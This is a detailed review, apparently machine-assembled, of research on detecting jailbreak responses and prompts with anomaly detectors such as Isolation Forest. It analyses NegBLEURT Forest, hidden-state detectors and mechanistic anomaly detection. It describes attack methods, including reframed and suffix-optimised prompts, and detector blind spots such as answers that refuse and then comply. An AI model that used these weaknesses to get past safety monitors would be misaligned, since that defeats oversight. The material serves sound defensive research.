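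On the Web of Science abstracts, Isolation Forest has an AUROC of 0.33 with averaged vectors from a contrastively trained Mistral, so it usually scores papers from engineering, medicine and other fields as more normal than the psychology papers it trained on. LOF reaches 0.67 on the same vectors. The test set has 18,065 abstracts, too many for this result to be chance. A likely explanation is that the psychology abstracts are widely spread and the others fall near the middle, where paths are long. If so, the ranking is reversed for the same reason as in the small numerical examples.

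The hate speech and offensive tweet datasets are the closest to harmful content. Cao and colleagues found the anomalies scattered among the normal tweets, and Isolation Forest did no better than chance on either dataset. The best score on hate speech was 0.64, from k-NN with one of OpenAI's smaller models. The results on offensive tweets are weak evidence because, with only 21 anomalies, random guessing would often score anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63. Cao and colleagues suggest that recognising such content often requires context missing from the tweet, such as the surrounding conversation or the speaker's intention.

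### Isolation Forest as a measuring instrument

Some researchers use Isolation Forest to judge the features themselves. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, wanted to know whether language models can help find faults in sensor readings from servers, pumps and water plants. They proceeded as follows:

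1. They converted each time step into a vector of the size that a language model accepts as a token.
2. They passed a window of up to 128 such steps through the model and joined its outputs into one long vector.
3. They shortened that vector with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most.
4. They fitted an Isolation Forest to the unlabelled windows and took its AUROC as a measure of how well the features separate faults from normal operation.

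Isolation Forest's AUROC, averaged over four datasets, was between 0.56 and 0.61 for the four main language models, which was better than its result on the raw readings. Hermary and colleagues then replaced the trained models with copies whose weights were random. These untrained copies scored about 0.60, and only one of the four trained models did better than its random copy. A larger trained model didn't help either. With two of the three ways of converting the readings, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored 0.07 to 0.08 lower than one with half a billion.

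The study shows that a better Isolation Forest score need not mean that the features capture more meaning. Passing data through a random network can be enough to make unusual points easier to isolate, an effect that Deep Isolation Forest is designed to use. The features in the study come from sensor readings, so it doesn't show that random weights would work as well for text.

A low Isolation Forest score also doesn't show that an embedding lacks the relevant information. On IMDB, Isolation Forest scores only 0.52 with OpenAI's large embedding, but k-NN scores 0.73 with the same embedding, so the embedding does capture some sentiment. Hermary and colleagues state the isolation assumption in their title and plan to try other detectors. A poor Isolation Forest result on jailbreak responses would likewise be weak evidence against an embedding unless other detectors also failed on it.

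### How far the results carry over to jailbreaks

The topic datasets resemble the answers of a chatbot with a narrow job. If a bank's chatbot normally discusses accounts and cards, instructions for making a weapon would differ from its usual answers as clearly as text about a company differs from text about an athlete. Even Isolation Forest might detect them, although it would be the weakest choice of the four detectors. A general-purpose chatbot's answers are more like 20Newsgroups, because the harmless ones already cover chemistry, security and medicine.

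Sentiment is a rougher stand-in for harm. Jailbreak responses may be harder to detect than negative reviews, because a negative review usually expresses its opinion throughout, while a harmful answer may differ from a harmless one only in a few quantities or steps. But they could be easier to detect if most of the other responses in a collection are refusals. A long, detailed answer differs from a refusal in length, content and attitude, much more than two film reviews differ from each other.

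The reviews and tweets were also written by thousands of people, whereas one chatbot may write all the responses in a collection, in much the same style. Less variation among the harmless answers could make a harmful one easier to spot, but the harmful one could also share their style, which would make it harder to spot. The benchmarks can't settle this because none of their datasets consists of one model's responses.

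The benchmarks' labels also come mostly from classification tasks, a limitation that *NLP-ADBench* acknowledges. Negative film reviews in IMDB, for example, are anomalies only because researchers labeled them that way. Isolation Forest is designed to detect unusual points, and negative reviews aren't unusual, which partly explains why it fails on IMDB. Jailbreak detection has the same problem whenever harmful answers aren't unusual.

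Spam may be the best comparison for a widely reused jailbreak, if the jailbreak's outputs resemble one another as closely as spam messages do. In that case, k-NN would be a poor choice for unlabelled data, and Isolation Forest or iNNE would be safer. If the training set contained only responses that had been checked and found harmless, k-NN would probably be the better choice again.

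## The direct experiment on jailbreak responses

In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) ran Isolation Forest on chatbots' answers to jailbreak attacks. The text benchmarks don't include such answers. Their detector compares each answer with about 50 typical refusals and classifies it as a successful jailbreak if it is an outlier among them. On unaltered attack prompts, it caught every successful jailbreak from both language models they tested, but it also flagged between a sixth and a fifth of the safe answers.

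### Prompts, models and labels

Sleem and colleagues took 161 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and JailbreakV-28K, two public collections of attacks. They sent the prompts to Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2-9b, small open models from Meta and Google, and checked by hand which attacks worked. The manual check was needed because many prompts that JailbreakV-28K lists as successful did not reliably produce a jailbreak.

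They also altered every prompt in three ways: replacing some of its words, inserting new ones, and swapping words. The main results use alterations of 25%, so each model has four sets of 161 prompts. Altering an attack often breaks it, and some defences rely on this.

Answers stopped at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. Any harmful material that a model would have produced later never reached the detector.

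### Why ordinary similarity was not enough

Before building the detector, Sleem and colleagues tested whether the answers to a successful attack disagree with one another more than the answers to a failed one. They generated ten answers to a prompt, R₁ to R₁₀, and calculated

consistency = maxᵢ (1/9) Σ S(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

where S is the similarity of two answers. The formula takes each answer's average similarity to the other nine and keeps the highest average. They expected a low value for successful attacks, on the theory that such an attack would produce some refusals and some harmful answers.

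They first measured S by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. It separated successful from failed attacks poorly because their values largely overlapped. The likely reason is that "I can help you with that request" and "I can't help you with that request" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an encoder may place them close together.

NegBLEURT, a similarity score designed to be sensitive to negation, worked better. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) created it in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* by further training a small version of an existing score, BLEURT. Most of the training data were sentence pairs, with a target of 1 for a paraphrase and 0 for a negated copy. On a test set of deliberately damaged translations, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, versus 0.15 for a standard version of BLEURT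 and 0.14 for cosine similarity with an ordinary sentence encoder.

Even NegBLEURT did not fully separate successful attacks from failed ones. Once about 20% of the prompt was altered, the middle halves of the two groups' scores overlapped. Sleem and colleagues therefore combined it with other features and compared one answer with a list of refusals, instead of comparing ten answers with one another.

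### From an answer to 2,304 numbers

The final detector works as follows.

1. **Extract one sentence.** A general-purpose classifier labels each sentence of the answer as refusal, apology or informative. The detector keeps the sentence that scores highest as a refusal or apology. If there is none, it keeps the first sentence. It trims long sentences towards a length of 15 to 20 words.
2. **Embed it.** A sentence encoder turns the chosen sentence into 768 numbers.
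3. **Compare it with each refusal.** NegBLEURT scores the sentence against about 50 reference refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request." This gives about 50 numbers.
4. **Compare it with the centre of the refusals.** The centre is the average of the reference embeddings, and the cosine similarity to it is a single number.
5. **Copy the similarities.** The detector repeats the 50 NegBLEURT scores until they fill 768 coordinates, and repeats the single cosine value 768 times.
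6. **Run Isolation Forest** on the resulting 3 × 768 = 2,304 coordinates.

The copying adds no information, but it strongly affects the trees, because a value that appears 768 times is 768 times as likely to be chosen for a cut as one that appears once.

| Features | Different values | Share of cuts without copying | Share of cuts with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 768 | 93.8% | 33.3% |
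| NegBLEURT scores | 50 | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Cosine similarity to the centre | 1 | 0.1% (1 in 819) | 33.3% |

Suppose the reference refusals have cosine values between 0.6 and 0.9, and a harmful answer has 0.1. A random cut on this value falls between 0.1 and 0.6 with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The first cut of a tree therefore has a 21% chance of isolating the harmful answer by its cosine value alone with copying, compared with 0.08% without it.

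This is a simple and effective remedy for dilution, but it requires knowing in advance which features to weight more heavily. It also means two thirds of the cuts use similarity to a refusal, and only one third use the text embedding itself.

### Results

Sleem and colleagues compared their detector with four others:

- String matching looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot".
- The perplexity detector flags text that is improbable according to a language model.
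- JailGuard alters the prompt and looks for disagreement among the answers.
- SmoothLLM also alters the prompt, then takes a majority vote over the answers.

They report precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are jailbreaks, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. The F1 score in the next table combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Prompts | String matching | Perplexity | JailGuard | SmoothLLM | NegBLEURT Forest |
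|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 0.165 | 0.292 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.899 |
| Llama-2, words replaced | 0.645 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.409 | 0.774 |
| Llama-2, words inserted | 0.610 | 0.144 | 0.222 | 0.431 | 0.769 |
| Llama-2, words swapped | 0.462 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.133 | 0.682 |
| Gemma-2, original | 0.836 | 0.640 | 0.575 | 0.985 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-2, words replaced | 0.739 | 0.638 | 0.347 | 0.766 | 0.845 |
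| Gemma-2, words inserted | 0.846 | 0.656 | 0.495 | 0.897 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2, words swapped | 0.571 | 0.403 | 0.395 | 0.515 | 0.881 |

NegBLEURT Forest has the highest F1 in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Gemma-2 with the original prompts, where SmoothLLM made two mistakes in 161 answers and NegBLEURT Forest made 16.

SmoothLLM's poor result on Llama-2 may partly reflect how this comparison scores it. Attacks on Llama-2 often stopped working after SmoothLLM altered the prompts, so its majority vote would tend to be "safe". That is the desired outcome for a defence, but the comparison counts it as a missed jailbreak. Sleem and colleagues also warn that methods such as JailGuard are hard to reproduce because their threshold choices are unclear, and this may have lowered some of the other scores.

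The comparison on altered prompts has a more serious problem. Accuracy, precision and recall together reveal how many of the 161 answers counted as successful attacks, and that number should be the same for every detector. With swapped words on Llama-2, string matching had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.300 and 14 errors, which fits only 6 successful attacks and 14 false alarms. NegBLEURT Forest also made 14 errors, but its recall of 0.750 and precision of 0.625 imply 20 successful attacks, of which it caught 15. The same calculation for all eight sets gives:

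| Prompts | Successful attacks implied by the other detectors' results | Successful attacks implied by NegBLEURT Forest's results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 74 | 76 |
| Llama-2, words replaced | 25 | 41 |
| Llama-2, words inserted | 24 | 39 |
| Llama-2, words swapped | 6 | 20 |
| Gemma-2, original | 65 | 65 |
| Gemma-2, words replaced | 54 | 92 |
| Gemma-2, words inserted | 68 | 83 |
| Gemma-2, words swapped | 36 | 84 |

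Sleem and colleagues say that they evaluated all the methods on the same test set, but either the answers or the labels must have differed. That difference can distort the F1 scores, which tend to rise with the share of positives. On Gemma-2 with swapped words, for example, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.37 if 36 attacks had succeeded and 0.69 if 84 had. So only the results on the original prompts, where the counts nearly agree, support a direct comparison. On those prompts, NegBLEURT Forest clearly performs best on Llama-2 but worse than SmoothLLM on Gemma-2.

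### Which parts do the work

Sleem and colleagues ran an ablation on all four sets combined, which gave 644 answers per model. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

| Version | Llama-2 precision | Llama-2 recall | Llama-2 F1 | Gemma-2 precision | Gemma-2 recall | Gemma-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
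| No NegBLEURT scores | 0.821 | 0.710 | 0.762 | 0.926 | 0.653 | 0.767 |
| No embedding | 0.756 | 0.920 | 0.830 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| Different encoder | 0.798 | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.945 | 0.639 | 0.762 |
| No sentence extraction | 0.593 | 0.932 | 0.726 | 0.849 | 0.920 | 0.883 |
| Half the references | 0.635 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.920 | 0.879 |

Removing the NegBLEURT scores lowers F1 by about 0.1 on both models, mainly because the detector misses more jailbreaks. Removing the embedding lowers F1 by 0.04 on Llama-2 but raises it by 0.03 on Gemma-2. The Gemma-2 results for the embedding and the sentence extraction contradict Sleem and colleagues' conclusion that every component helps.

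Even the small effect of removing the embedding may be noise. Adding up the counts implied by the four main tests gives the full detector an F1 of about 0.82 on Llama-2 and 0.88 on Gemma-2, but the ablation study reports 0.869 and 0.868 on supposedly the same data. The unexplained gap on Llama-2, about 0.05, is larger than the effect of removing the embedding.

The experiment is weak evidence that Isolation Forest can detect jailbreaks in text-embedding space, because the detector does about as well without the embedding. A forest that used only similarity to refusals would have 51 features, all chosen for the task, which is a much easier problem than detecting jailbreaks from 768 general-purpose coordinates.

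The ablations also don't show whether Isolation Forest is necessary, because none replaces it with something simpler, such as a cut-off on the average NegBLEURT score or k-NN on the same features. None removes only the cosine value either, so its contribution is unknown even though a third of the forest's splits use it.

### The hidden threshold

Sleem and colleagues set the contamination rate to 1/(N+1), where N is the number of reference refusals. This is a threshold, although they present their method as working without a predefined one. It corresponds to adding one new answer to the N refusals and flagging the most anomalous of the N+1 items.

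The rate predicts how often the detector should raise a false alarm. If a model's live refusals resembled the references in every respect, each of the 51 items would be equally likely to rank as the most anomalous. A live refusal would then be flagged about once in 51 times, or 2%. The results for Llama-2 with the original prompts imply a much higher rate:

- An accuracy of 0.894 on 161 answers means 144 correct decisions and 17 errors.
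- A recall of 1.000 means that no jailbreak was missed, so all 17 errors are false alarms.
- A precision of 0.817 means that the 17 false alarms are 18.3% of the flagged answers, so the detector flagged 93 answers.
- Of these, 93 − 17 = 76 were jailbreaks, which leaves 161 − 76 = 85 safe answers.
- The false positive rate is 17/85, or 20%.

At a false-alarm rate of one in 51, the 85 safe answers would have produced fewer than two false alarms. On Gemma-2 with the original prompts, the same calculation gives about 16 false alarms among 96 safe answers, or 17%.

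One probable cause is that the references are tidier than live refusals. Sleem and colleagues collected them by sending simple harmful prompts to models, then removed by hand any parts that weren't refusals. A live refusal may mention the specific request or add a long explanation. Some safe answers may also have been irrelevant or useless rather than refusals, and these would stand out from the references too.

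The number of references also affects the threshold. Using 25 references instead of 50 raises the contamination rate from 1/51 to 1/26. In the ablation on Llama-2, this change raised recall from 0.883 to 0.944, but it also raised the implied number of false alarms from 24 to 88 among 482 safe answers. False alarms rose more than the change in contamination rate alone would explain, probably because 25 refusals also cover fewer ways of refusing.

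The rule has two advantages. Setting it requires no labelled jailbreaks, although someone has to collect and clean the refusals. And if the detector compares each answer separately with the refusals, as seems likely from the rate, near-copies of a popular jailbreak can't mask one another.

### Answers that refuse and then comply

Sleem and colleagues mention jailbreak responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, but their extraction step probably hides them. If a model writes, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with forging documents," and then spends three paragraphs explaining how forgers do it, the detector keeps only the apology. The embedding and both kinds of similarity are then computed from text that looks like an ordinary refusal.

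They added the extraction step to solve the opposite problem. A real refusal often contains other material, such as safety advice or an answer to a harmless part of the question, which can make the full text look unlike the references. Their ablation shows the trade-off. These are the approximate numbers of errors that it implies:

| Model | Version | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
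| Llama-2 | Full answer | 11 | 103 |
| Llama-2 | One sentence | 19 | 24 |
| Gemma-2 | Full answer | 26 | 53 |
| Gemma-2 | One sentence | 60 | 20 |

On Llama-2, keeping only the first sentence prevents about 79 false alarms but misses eight more jailbreaks. On Gemma-2, it prevents 33 false alarms but misses 34 more jailbreaks. Sleem and colleagues don't report how many of the missed answers began with a refusal and complied later. Others may have begun with a harmless introductory sentence instead of a refusal, and the detector would have kept only that sentence.

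Newer methods for judging jailbreaks look at the rest of the answer. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat a refusal as an intermediate signal rather than a verdict. They give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation, so an answer that condemns forgery but gives usable instructions still counts as harmful.

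*JailMeter* (2026) also extracts parts of an answer, but it looks for evidence that the model complied instead of for a refusal. Its judgments matched human labels on 97.27% of the answers in its own test set. JailMeter is a judge built from several language-model agents, not an anomaly detector, so this figure isn't directly comparable with NegBLEURT Forest's. But the result shows that extracting part of an answer doesn't necessarily hide the harm.

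Keeping the refusing sentence works well when a response offers help first and then refuses, as in "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which uses a detector to recognise refusals while a model is writing, examined 241 refusals that its detector had missed. Of these, 31 opened as if the model would comply and declined later. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before providing any of the requested content, so a detector that read only the opening would misjudge them, but searching for the refusal would avoid this error. In the other two, the model had already provided part of what the user wanted.

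### A refusal is the only normal answer

The main limitation of the experiment is that its references for normal responses were all refusals. Every prompt was an attack, and the study included no ordinary helpful answers, so it does not test whether Isolation Forest can find harmful answers among them.

The detector would probably fail to pick out jailbreaks among everyday responses. If someone asks for a lasagne recipe and the model replies, "Here is a simple recipe for four people," that reply is no more like a refusal than a harmful answer is. Among 1,000 everyday responses with 970 helpful answers, 20 refusals and 10 jailbreaks, the detector could flag nearly all the helpful answers.

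Replacing the refusals with ordinary answers would not easily solve the problem. Refusals resemble one another, so 50 of them can cover much of their variety. Helpful answers can be about anything, and the benchmark results on mixed discussion groups suggest that anomalies are hard to find when normal texts vary this much.

Even refusals change over time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals included a safer alternative that the model actually provided, such as relevant information or resources. About 10% of refusals were implicit, meaning the model never directly declined the request.

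A list of reference refusals like "I apologize, but I cannot" would therefore need regular updating. Implicit refusals are especially difficult because the extraction step may find no refusing sentence and use the first sentence instead, which could make a safe answer look like a jailbreak.

NegBLEURT Forest is better suited to testing a model's defences, where the tester knows that every prompt is harmful and wants to count how many attacks succeeded. Its precision would still depend on how often they do. In the original Llama-2 test, 47% of the answers were jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues attacked eight open models and found that 18.65% of the answers were unsafe. If the detector again caught every jailbreak and flagged 20% of safe answers, its precision at that rate would be

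0.1865 / (0.1865 + 0.8135 × 0.20) ≈ 0.53

compared with 0.817 in the original test. Nearly half of the apparent jailbreaks would be false alarms, so a tester who simply counted flagged answers would make the model look much less safe than it is.

### Later tests of the idea

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* comes closest to a replication. It tested a simplified version of the detector, which looked for inconsistency among several answers to the same prompt and used Isolation Forest to find anomalies. This version had higher recall than a classifier trained on word frequencies, but its precision was consistently low, with many false positives. The study gives no exact figures for this version, and it took its labels from automatic rules instead of human judgement.

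Low precision is unsurprising when jailbreaks are rare. For Gemma, one of the models in that study, only about 2% of the test cases were positive. At that rate, a detector with perfect recall and a 20% false positive rate would have a precision of about 9%. The result is consistent with the false-alarm calculation above. However, the simplified detector omits much of the original design, so the result doesn't show how well the full version would have done.

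Another experiment casts doubt on inconsistency as a sign of an attack. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports a test of semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. The researchers hoped it would distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in JailbreakBench with an AUROC at least 0.1 higher than that of a simple consistency measure, but it did worse than simple baselines, including the variance of the embeddings. The experiment used responses to classify prompts and did not involve Isolation Forest.

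NegBLEURT Forest uses only the response, without the context of the prompt. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) adds the prompt's embedding to supply that context. It fits separate models to the embeddings of safe and unsafe examples, which requires labels, and classifies a new response by which model predicts it better. Adding the prompt's embedding consistently improved the results, especially for violations that depend on the prompt and response together.

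In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing experiment because they fitted anomaly detectors to ordinary safe conversations. One detector measured perplexity and the other used Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average after allowing for how the coordinates vary together. They combined these with a safety classifier trained on labelled conversations and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The classifier alone caught 46% of jailbreaks, and adding both detectors raised this to 70%.

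The experiment did not include Isolation Forest. The detectors scored the prompt and the response together, and the jailbreak prompts were themselves unusual, so the improvement may not come from the responses. For extremely flattering answers to ordinary prompts, where only the response was unusual, adding both detectors raised the share caught from 50% to 60%.

Treating everything unfamiliar as suspicious also caused false positives. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the classifier combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%.

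## Experiments on the model's internal states

An answer can look ordinary even when the computation behind it was unusual. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, each working on the previous layer's output. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a vector, often of thousands of numbers, that encodes the token and its context.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) hypothesize that jailbreak prompts leave distinct patterns in the model's hidden states, whatever the model outputs. If so, hidden states could separate answers that a text embedding can't. The limit for fixed features would still apply, but to a richer set of features. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a chatbot's operator has but an outside tester usually doesn't.

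Kadali and Papalexakis train a classifier on labelled prompts. Two other teams have fitted Isolation Forest to internal signals. One used a few dozen carefully constructed features, and the other used raw hidden states.

### From hidden states to ranks

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector of jailbreak prompts.

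1. Collect 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones as references. None of them is a jailbreak.
2. Run a new prompt through the model and take the hidden state of its last token at each layer.
3. At each layer, sort all 1,600 references by their distance from the new prompt, nearest first.
4. Find the ten nearest harmless references and average their positions in the sorted list. This gives one number per layer.
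5. Fit Isolation Forest on these lists of numbers for harmless prompts only, with 500 trees and subsamples of 512.
6. Set the threshold so that the forest flags a chosen share of harmless prompts, such as 5%.

If the ten nearest references are all harmless, they hold positions 1 to 10, and their average position is 5.5. If 50 harmful references are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless references hold positions 51 to 60 at the earliest, and their average position is at least 55.5.

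A harmless prompt should have low numbers at every layer. A jailbreak prompt wraps a harmful request in text designed to make the model accept it, so Zhang and colleagues expected it to resemble harmful prompts at some layers and harmless ones at others. Prompts from one attack, AutoDAN, roughly matched this expectation. They were closer to the harmful references around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22.

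For Llama-2-7B, the method replaces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates with 32 numbers, one per layer, which nearly eliminates dilution. With subsamples of 512, a path can contain up to 9 cuts. If only one layer were informative, about 25% of paths would use it, compared with 1% for a single useful coordinate in a 768-dimensional embedding. If eight layers were informative, 92% of paths would use at least one of them.

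The ranks also place jailbreaks at the edge of the data, where Isolation Forest works best. No prompt can have an average rank below 5.5, so unusual prompts differ by having higher numbers.

The detector's mean AUROC over ten kinds of attack was 0.94 on Llama-2-7B and between 0.92 and 0.95 on three other models. Its lowest AUROC for any attack on any model was 0.835. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven other detectors, and it came first in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack.

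They also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods. The detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and only 2% of the dangerous-sounding ones. These figures cover just one kind of attack. The false positive rate could also be higher for dangerous-sounding prompts from other sources, because 200 of the harmless references came from the same collection as the ones tested. But those references alone don't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues added dangerous-sounding harmless prompts to the other detectors' training data, false alarms fell, but six of the seven also caught fewer jailbreaks.

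The detector catches far fewer jailbreaks when the false positive rate must be very low. In a test on the same kind of attack, it caught 93% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

When attackers optimised their prompts against MTK, it caught fewer jailbreaks than before, but still most of them. Each of the four other detectors caught less than a third when attackers targeted it in the same way.

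### How much credit the forest deserves

Zhang and colleagues replaced Isolation Forest with two other detectors, using the same ranks on Llama-2-7B. One was a one-class SVM, and the other used principal component analysis (PCA). The AUROC results were:

| Attack | Isolation Forest | One-class SVM | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.927 | 0.900 | 0.865 |
| DrAttack | 0.959 | 0.878 | 0.806 |
| GCG | 0.929 | 0.856 | 0.770 |
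| Average | 0.938 | 0.878 | 0.814 |

They conclude that performance is strong whichever detector is used, because the ranks already separate the prompts well. The ranks clearly account for much of the performance, since even PCA is far above chance. But the choice of detector also matters, as Isolation Forest misranks about 6% of pairs, compared with 12% for the one-class SVM and 19% for PCA. In the text benchmarks with clean training data, by contrast, the one-class SVM had a higher average than Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest seems to benefit from having a few informative coordinates.

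Some of the forest's lead may come from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues chose its subsample size after comparing detection results. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, averaging the 32 numbers and flagging any prompt whose average is above a threshold. If that did equally well, the forest would be unnecessary.

MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks and trains its forest only on harmless prompts, but it also needs labelled harmful prompts as references. Without the 800 harmful references, the ten nearest harmless references would always rank 1 to 10, so every prompt would get the same average rank, 5.5, at every layer.

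The harmful references also overlap with the test data, because Zhang and colleagues built all their attacks from requests in AdvBench, a public collection that supplied some of the references. The overlap probably doesn't explain the good results. AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with harmful references from AdvBench alone, depending on the harmless references, and between 0.82 and 0.93 with references from a different collection, SafeRLHF.

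The more important limitation for detecting jailbreak responses is that MTK checks only prompts. It runs before the model has written anything, so it doesn't distinguish attacks the model would refuse from attacks that would succeed. MTK is useful for blocking attacks, but its results don't show that harmful responses can be detected from the hidden states.

### Separating the request from its framing

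FrameShield also checks prompts, but it looks for unusual presentation. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Hiding in Plain Text* for attacks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, such as by presenting a request for help cheating in an exam as a film script scene.

They first trained a small neural network to split a hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Its training data consisted of pairs of prompts that shared a goal but not a framing, or a framing but not a goal. The detector then uses only the framing vector:

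1. It takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and rescales them so that all directions have equal variance.
2. It sets aside the directions that accounted for 80% of the variance before rescaling.
3. It scores a new prompt by its squared distance from the average along the remaining directions, and flags scores above the 95th percentile.

Harmless prompts vary little along the remaining directions, so even a small deviation along them is unusual. Each of these directions can combine many coordinates, so FrameShield can detect differences that an axis-parallel split would miss.

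On eight models, FrameShield's accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states. The FrameShield figures are for a version that selects the most informative layer using both harmless and harmful prompts. A version that always uses the last layer scored between 0.58 and 0.82, and did worse than JBShield on Llama-2-7B. The training pairs and test prompts came from the same corpus, which may have made the task easier.

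Like MTK, FrameShield depends on labels in a hidden way. It fits its anomaly detector on harmless prompts, but it also uses harmful prompts to help shape the features and select the layer.

Changes across a prompt can also be more informative than averages. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain a model's intermediate layers were about each next token. Average uncertainty hardly distinguished jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, but the trend in uncertainty along the prompt distinguished them better, especially in the middle layers. Uncertainty fell during jailbreak prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, so someone without labelled examples wouldn't know which trend indicated a jailbreak.

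### Hidden states of a response

In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu tested responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to 800 harmful prompts with an added string of text optimised to make the model comply. The model refused 752 of them and gave a harmful answer to only 47. Xu averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens of each response, then compared the response's distances from its five nearest refusals and its five nearest harmful answers in the training data. A response scored higher the closer it was to the harmful answers relative to the refusals.

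This detector uses labels for both classes and doesn't use Isolation Forest. On the test set, its AUROC was 0.960, but its average precision was only 0.587. Average precision is roughly the average share of flagged responses that are harmful.

The two numbers are compatible because the test set contained 226 refusals and only 14 harmful answers. An AUROC of 0.960 means that, on average, a harmful answer scores above 96% of the refusals and below the other 4%, which is about nine refusals. With only 14 harmful answers in total, a list of the highest-scoring responses therefore contains many refusals.

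The results at Xu's chosen threshold show the same effect. An accuracy of 0.883 on 240 responses means 28 errors. Combined with the reported F1 score of 0.481, this implies that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and raised 27 false alarms. Its true positive rate was therefore 93% and its false positive rate 12%, but only 13 of the 40 flagged responses were harmful, a precision of 0.33. If harmful answers and refusals had been equally common, the same two rates would have given a precision of 0.89. (Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of jailbreak and harmless prompts, so their precision figures avoid this problem.)

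Xu attributes the low average precision to the harmful answers being widely scattered. On average, they were indeed about as far from each other (2.98) as from refusals (2.91), while refusals were much closer together (1.33). A one-class detector fitted on refusals might suit this pattern, since harmful answers lie more than twice as far from refusals as refusals do from each other. But like NegBLEURT Forest, it would probably also flag ordinary helpful answers.

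Xu compared harmful answers with ordinary ones by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' centres by the spread within the groups. At the most informative layer, this ratio was 0.253 for harmful and ordinary answers, and 0.275 for harmful answers and refusals. So hidden states may separate harmful answers from ordinary ones almost as well as from refusals. But only the harmful prompts had an added string, and a response's hidden states also depend on its prompt, so some of the difference could come from the string instead of the answer.

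Xu's experiment provides some evidence that the difference between harmful answers and refusals affects the model's behaviour. When Xu shifted the hidden states from the average harmful answer towards the average refusal, 11 of the 14 prompts that had produced harmful answers no longer did, and all 50 harmless prompts tested still got normal answers.

Fourteen harmful answers are too few for precise conclusions. If a response opens with an apology and complies later, the eight-token window captures only the apology, a limitation NegBLEURT Forest shares.

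### Normal answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to identify normal-looking outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, described the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, using the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally, the model predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to replace it with a perfect fake, the model predicts the same image for a different reason. The theft can't be detected from the prediction alone, but examining the computation that produced the prediction might reveal it.

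Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. It proposes explaining why a model behaves as it does on trusted examples, then checking whether the explanation holds for a new one. ARC had no satisfactory definition of such an explanation when it made the proposal. The approach also requires telling apart different reasons for an output, and ARC's later post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether this is possible.

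Jailbreak responses that look typical could fit this description. A model may write harmless instructions because nothing in the request calls for a refusal, and harmful instructions because the prompt has suppressed the refusal. The two responses could look alike even though the model's internal computations differ.

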